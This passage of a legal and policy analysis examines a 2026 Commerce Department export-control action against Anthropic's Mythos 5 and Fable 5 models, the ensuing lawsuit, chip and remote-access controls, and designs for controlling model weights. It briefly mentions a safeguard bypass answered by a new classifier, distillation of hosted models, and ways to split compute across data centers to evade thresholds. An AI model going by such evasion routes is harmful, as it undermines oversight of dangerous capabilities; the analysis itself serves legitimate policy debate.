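The letter's main requirement doesn't clearly cover customers' use of the models, since it mentions only exporting, reexporting and transferring them. On a narrow reading, Anthropic needed a license only to send the weights abroad or give foreign staff access to them, and could have kept serving customers. Few companies would have risked criminal penalties on that reading, and the second letter suggests that Commerce did mean to cover use, because in it Lutnick decided to let trusted partners "access" Mythos 5 and "accordingly" removed the license requirement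 for exporting it to them.

The student's case depends on the deemed export rule in section 734.13 of the EAR, which covers only releases of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review argues that a chatbot's user receives neither. The student sees only the chatbot's reply, not the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

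Under BIS's traditional view of cloud software, nothing left the country in the case of the friend in Paris. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on the three advisory opinions behind that view, and that all three were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

Mayer Brown also raises a more basic objection. Under the EAR, technology is information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter didn't identify any item for which Mythos 5 or Fable 5 was required.

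In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled items. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown also cited this as a sign that existing law doesn't give BIS that power. The bill is some evidence for their reading, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency arguably already has.

The government has a better case than these objections suggest, though it has to be assembled from several arguments:

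- Weights are probably technology, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably a release. Harvard Law Review accepts this point. It would support the letter's application to some of Anthropic's staff.
- A model's answers might be technology too. Rozenshtein observes that instructions for developing or using hacking tools could fit the definition, and Anthropic plainly does send its answers to users.
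- Users can distill a hosted model by training a rival on its answers. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to argue that access amounts to a release because foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities this way, a danger that Anthropic itself has often warned about.

The argument about answers seems the most promising. Section 744.22 applies to any item subject to the EAR, so Commerce wouldn't have to show that an exploit fits an entry on the control list, only that sending it to a user in Paris is an export. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking, and the letter named the models rather than any kind of answer. Commerce would have to argue that it needed to block all answers because Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate the dangerous ones from the rest. As Rozenshtein says, that argument depends on whether the filters worked, which the two sides disputed.

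Distillation is a weaker basis. Harvard Law Review compares it with reverse engineering. A skilled person can sometimes recover source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, yet the EAR doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. Commerce's case is, if anything, weaker for distillation, because reverse engineering may recover part of the original code, while distillation never recovers the model's weights and only produces a different model that behaves similarly.

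Even if access is an export, Commerce has to connect a worldwide ban to a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries. Harvard Law Review calls the choice of section odd for that reason. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for covering every foreign person regardless of country or end use. The best defense of the ban is that the rule covers diversion as well as direct use. Chinese or Russian intelligence could open accounts through people in Paris or Singapore, and Anthropic could not tell those people from other customers. That risk is real, but an agent could also recruit an American, whom the letter left free to use the models. The risk of diversion is also a poor explanation for barring Anthropic's own foreign engineers, whose identities the company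 knew.

Some defenses of the letter rely more on caution than on the text of the regulations. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, found the government's case persuasive because export controls have long covered intangible technology, and because it is safer to stop a suspected deemed export first and settle the technical merits later. That approach is sensible for an item the law clearly covers, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether the law covers remote use at all. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) said the order expanded export law from transfers of sensitive technology to "the mere usage" of AI models.

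Section 734.7, the exemption for published software, would have been a weak defense for Anthropic. Harvard Law Review suggests that the company might have invoked it because so many people could use the models, but customers couldn't redistribute Fable 5, so it wasn't published in the sense the exemption requires.

The critics seem to be right about ordinary use. Going by BIS's past statements, neither the student nor the friend in Paris received an export of the model, though some answers they could have requested might themselves have been exports. Commerce had a stronger case regarding foreign employees who handled the weights.

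Using another statute would not have easily solved the problem. Harvard Law Review notes that Treasury's sanctions powers already cover some cloud services for Russia. However, the law that grants those powers bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### The terms of the withdrawal, and the lawsuit

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three commitments by Anthropic, which Spencer Fane summarizes as looking for and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick also wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

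Anthropic had already trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to stop the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier worked in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic's announcement went further than the letter's three points. The company promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with staff to help test both. It also promised to share information about serious bypasses quickly, give government researchers significant computing power, and work with competitors on a common voluntary standard. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it isn't clear how much Anthropic conceded to get the models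 back.

It is also unclear which commitments Anthropic has to keep to avoid another license requirement. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose one if the company "fail[s] to adhere to its commitments" or if circumstances change, a condition broad enough to cover most broken commitments too. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

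The license requirement was in tension with an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, ten days before the first letter. The order set up a voluntary system for sharing new models with the government and, as Spencer Fane notes, expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, though there was no public sign that it had received a letter. Kessler told the House committee that companies that don't use the voluntary system now know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

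Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform around Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the US government in federal court in Washington, asking a judge to vacate the order and signaling that it would seek an injunction, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

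No court appears to have ruled on the letter. Commerce withdrew it a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could answer that Commerce had kept the right to issue another such letter.

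## What can still reach a cyber-capable model, and what could replace the entry

Suppose in December 2026 an American lab has a closed model that can break into hardened networks. The lab wants to copy the weights to servers abroad so that customers there get faster answers. It no longer needs a license for most destinations. The remaining controls depend mainly on who receives the weights and what the lab knows about the recipients' plans.

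### Classifying the weights

The weights are still subject to the EAR because they are of US origin and the lab hasn't published them. According to the Harvard Law Review, weights are probably "technology". They no longer have their own entry, so they are most likely EAR99.

The main uncertainty is over the cybersecurity entries, which probably cover a closed model tuned to write exploits but not a general model. A lab that has trained its model heavily on hacking tasks could ask BIS for a ruling. It could also treat the weights as controlled and rely on License Exception ACE, which covers most private recipients outside China and similar countries.

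Exporters can send EAR99 items to most of the world without a license. That includes China, because the US arms embargo on China doesn't extend to ordinary commercial technology. The table compares the rules in December 2026, assuming the weights are EAR99, with what 4E091 required on paper once its security conditions applied.

| Transfer by the American lab | Under 4E091 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
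| To its own server in Germany | No license if the facility met the security conditions | No license |
| To an Indian bank | License, with a presumption of denial | No license |
| To its own server in Shanghai | License | No license unless an end-use or end-user rule applies |
| To a Chinese company on the Entity List | License | License, for most listed companies |
| To a company in Cuba | License | License |

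The storage rules for the German lab also changed, although it needs no license in either column. Under License Exception AIA, the lab had to keep the file in a guarded facility that an outside assessor checked every year. The EAR would now let it use an ordinary rented server.

### Embargoes, lists and end uses

US embargoes cover almost everything sent to Cuba, Iran and North Korea, including EAR99 technology. They are simple to apply but stop few transfers that an American lab would want to make.

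The Entity List names foreign companies, institutions and people that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a license to send most of them any item subject to the EAR. A listed company can avoid this requirement by acting through an unlisted one. In September 2025 BIS extended the controls to companies at least half owned by listed parties, but suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a lab can generally send weights to an unlisted subsidiary unless it knows the listed parent will receive them.

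Part 744 of the EAR also restricts exports by end use. An exporter needs a license for any item, including EAR99 items, that it knows is destined for certain work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles. It also needs a license if it knows the item is destined for military-intelligence use in China, Russia or several other countries, under the rule Commerce cited in its June letter to Anthropic.

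None of these rules covers hacking as such, which leaves a large gap for a model whose main danger is hacking. License Exception ACE bars exports to people who plan to attack computers without permission, but its conditions apply only to exporters who need the exception. The rule on military intelligence covers intelligence units of the armed services, so it apparently doesn't cover China's Ministry of State Security, which is a civilian agency.

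A separate rule on military end users does cover civilian intelligence agencies, but for China it applies only to a list of items that have their own ECCNs. In July 2024 BIS proposed extending the rule to every item subject to the EAR, so a lab should check the current text. If Commerce learned of the transfer in time, it could still send the lab a letter requiring a license.

### Support by Americans, and the May 2025 policy statement

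Section 744.6 restricts what US persons do, whatever items they use. Without a license, they may not knowingly support weapons programs or military intelligence in the countries concerned. "Support" includes services, so an American engineer in Dubai could break the rule by helping Chinese military intelligence run a model, even one that a Chinese company trained and published. The rule doesn't apply to a foreign engineer who does the same work, or to an American who doesn't know who the client is.

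BIS applied these rules to AI training in a policy statement on 13 May 2025, the day it announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule on its website. It warned that an exporter may need a license to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider if the exporter knows that the provider will use them to train a model for a company headquartered in China or another D:5 country, and that the model is for weapons or military-intelligence use. A provider that already has the chips may need permission before it starts such work. Americans may also need a license to help with the training.

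The statement explained existing law and added no license requirement. It was useful as a warning, because cloud providers might not have realized that export controls could apply to renting out chips. But customers rarely say that a model is for military intelligence, and training a general model produces the same capabilities whether or not anyone has yet decided to use it for spying. The statement also concerned training, so it does little to stop someone who already has the weights from running them.

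### The November 2026 control on remote access

The new section 744.24 requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the data center will give companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country access to a significant amount of computing power. This applies even if the exporter doesn't know what a model is for. Morrison Foerster puts the computing power threshold at 12,000,000 in aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP).

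A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40 percent of their top speed, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold is so low that it would stop a Chinese company from renting a cluster in Malaysia to train a leading model, as long as the data center and its suppliers obey the rule.

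Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A trillion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter fills the memory of 25 H100s, so 750 could hold more than 20 copies with memory left over to run them. A Chinese company that had obtained an American model's weights could rent enough chips to use them and stay well under the threshold.

BIS anticipated several ways around the control:

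- Operators can't split a cluster among several buildings, because BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unit.
- The rule covers later changes of use. An operator that bought chips for European customers and then wants to rent them to Chinese ones above the threshold needs a license first.
- Putting the chips inside a foreign-made product doesn't help. The usual allowance for small amounts of US content doesn't apply.
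- Operators that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

The rule's wording seems to allow a Chinese company to rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected data centers. That arrangement would be poor for training, which requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but fine for running many copies of a finished model.

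The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews license applications under this control case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, because it doesn't think they pose the same threat.

The rule affects the American lab more when it buys chips than when it moves weights. BIS now also requires a license to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The lab could therefore equip its own data center in Brazil and then copy the weights there, both without a license. It is less clear whether a lab that answers Chinese companies' requests from a foreign data center is giving them "indirect" access to computing power. If it is, a very large API customer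 could bring the data center under the rule.

### What the June 2026 executive order asks of developers

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals directly with models that are good at hacking. Trump told several agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to be "covered frontier models".

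Developers can then join a voluntary framework under which they can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give it access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order contains no rule on where a developer may store its weights or how well it must guard them.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order sets no penalty for developers that stay out, but that those developers may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners.

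A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by the deadline, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it as of 10 September. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said that it was still unpublished, and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could matter a great deal to a lab that wants to give an allied ministry its own copy of a model.

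Critics doubt that the system is voluntary. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached a similar view from the other side of politics, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. The order's text partly supports them. Trump wrote that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, but he also preserved agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore require a license under export control law ten days later without contradicting the order's wording. Developers deciding whether to cooperate have to consider that possibility.

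### Three possible replacements

BIS has a quick way to write a new entry for weights. Mayer Brown suggests that once the government has identified the technical features that worry it, BIS could publish a control in the 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that need control before a permanent entry is ready. BIS used the series in January 2020 for AI software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images. Such a control is public and applies to every developer.

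Congress may also change what BIS can do with an entry. Mayer Brown describes the House's Remote Access Security Act as covering remote access to items "subject to the EAR", which would include EAR99 weights, but Rozenshtein describes it as covering "controlled" technology. If Rozenshtein's narrower description is right, BIS would probably need a new entry before it could use the act to restrict a hosted model.

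A new entry would need a way to identify dangerous models. The alternative is to have no entry and rely on controlling chips and cloud services.

| Design | What it would need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revised compute line | A lower figure, regular updates and clear counting rules | Catches many harmless models |
| Tested-capability line | A trusted test, a tester and a rule for untested models | Slow, and the test soon becomes too easy |
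| Chips and cloud access alone | Honest data centers and good information about customers | Does nothing once someone has the weights |

A compute threshold is the easiest of the three to apply, because developers can predict which models will cross it. BIS would have to settle questions it left open in 2025, such as whether to count the compute a model uses to generate answers during reinforcement learning. It would also have to keep lowering the threshold, to about 2.8 × 10^24 operations by January 2027 if algorithms keep improving sixfold a year. Meta used more than ten times that for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, when no model could complete an expert-level hacking challenge in AISI's tests. A similar closed model would need a license under the new threshold even though it would be of little use to a serious attacker, so the threshold would work only as a first filter.

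A control based on tested capability would track the danger much better. BIS could require a license for any closed model that can take over a hardened network without help, however its developer trained it. BIS could use the NSA's benchmark as the test, but exporters can't classify their own models against a secret threshold. The government would have to tell each developer the result privately or publish a simpler test that gives similar results.

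The tester would also need fixed limits on tokens and tools, and would have to turn off the model's safeguards. Someone other than the developer should run the test, because a developer might test its model half-heartedly to avoid the control. BIS would also need an interim rule for untested models, because otherwise a lab could copy the weights abroad on the day training ended.

Control through chips and cloud access alone is closest to current policy. Its advantage is that chips are physical objects, made in known quantities, that large data centers can't easily hide. It also works against foreign companies that want to train their own models, which no control on American weights can stop. But BIS depends on data centers to find out who really owns their customers, and its rule targets companies from particular countries, so a criminal group in a country outside D:5 could rent the same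 chips freely.

The compute and test designs would work best together, much as Heim and Koessler proposed: a low compute threshold would determine which models need testing, and the results would determine which weights need protection. The licensing rules could also be less strict than in 2025. BIS could let a lab keep dangerous weights in most countries if the facility is secure, and apply the presumption of denial only to recipients it has a specific reason to distrust. That would keep the most useful part of License Exception AIA without the country ranking that placed Poland below Germany.

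### The case against a new entry

Labs already have a strong reason to protect their weights, which are among their most valuable assets. Few would put a leading model on a badly guarded server just because the law allowed it. But a lab whose weights are stolen suffers only part of the harm. It loses business, while the hospitals and companies that attackers break into with the model suffer the rest. The lab will therefore tend to spend less on security than the public would want.

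Critics also doubt that a control would achieve much when open models are only months behind. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that policymakers should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims and impose serious costs, and should preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread. A delay would still help if defenders used it to fix software flaws, but would otherwise mostly postpone the same attacks. Trump's June order set up a clearinghouse to find these flaws and coordinate repairs, and four to seven months is long enough to fix many of them.

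The commercial objection to the controls is that they drive customers to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, note that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the day after the June letter and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese lab promoted its own model as having no export control risk. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

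This is good evidence that foreign customers noticed the shutdown, but weaker evidence about a control on weights. Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so at most the letter affected when and how the company marketed it. Most of the growth on OpenRouter probably came from low prices, since the growth began long before Commerce restricted any model. And foreign customers lost access in June because Anthropic switched off a hosted service, which 4E091 would not have restricted.

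Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs were born abroad. This is a strong objection to the June letter, but 4E091 exempted most of those people, and a new entry could do the same.

The commercial objection would apply much more strongly to a control on publishing weights. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would steer the world toward Chinese models, because most governments, universities and startups can't build a leading model themselves.

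### The case for one

Supporters of tighter controls worry that weights could leak and that adversaries could retrain American models for malicious purposes, according to Tech Policy Press. Security conditions in an export rule would protect only the copies held abroad, while a domestic security law could also protect the lab's own servers. BIS can't write such a law under its export powers, but it could restore the conditions for foreign facilities with a new rule.

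Better security also can't stop a foreign government from ordering a local data center company to hand over weights stored there, or from arresting an employee who refuses. A lab would normally consider this risk before choosing a country, but it might judge it differently from the US government, which knows more about foreign intelligence services. A license application gives US officials a chance to object before the lab copies the weights abroad.

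The argument about one-off letters is more mixed. Just Security warned in June that Commerce may have only private directives to use, which leave industry and the public uninformed, unless the government considers broader AI safety rules. With a published entry, every developer would know in advance which weights need a license and on what terms, and courts would have a rule to review. If weights count as speech, an entry with clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal would be much easier to defend than a letter.

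A weights entry wouldn't have prevented the June dispute, which was about access to a hosted model. Rozenshtein argues that Congress must set standards and a process if the federal government is going to switch frontier models on and off. A new entry could replace letters about copies of the weights, but letters about access would continue until Congress acted or a court stopped them.

The case for an entry seems stronger for the few models that have shown hacking ability in tests than for every model above a compute threshold. For those few, the burden of secure storage is small compared with the harm a leak could do, and an American lab can still sell access to them almost everywhere.

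### Copying abilities without copying weights

Even a perfect control on weights wouldn't stop distillation, because a company that trains its model on another model's answers never receives the weights.

Even the strict data limit in License Exception AIA would have left plenty of room for a rival to train on a model's outputs. A trillion-parameter model could have sent out just under two trillion bytes in six months, or roughly 500 billion tokens of text at about four bytes per token. Even a tenth of that would allow a great deal of training, and the secured API that most services would have used had no such limit.

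Developers can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are, watching for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions, and hiding the model's reasoning. None of these measures is reliable, because a rival can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. The copy is usually worse than the original, but it may still be good at the tasks the rival chose, which could include hacking.

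According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models. The publication opposes a ban but wants any government risk review to include open models. Restrictions might discourage other companies from copying American models, but they would come too late for models that people have already downloaded.
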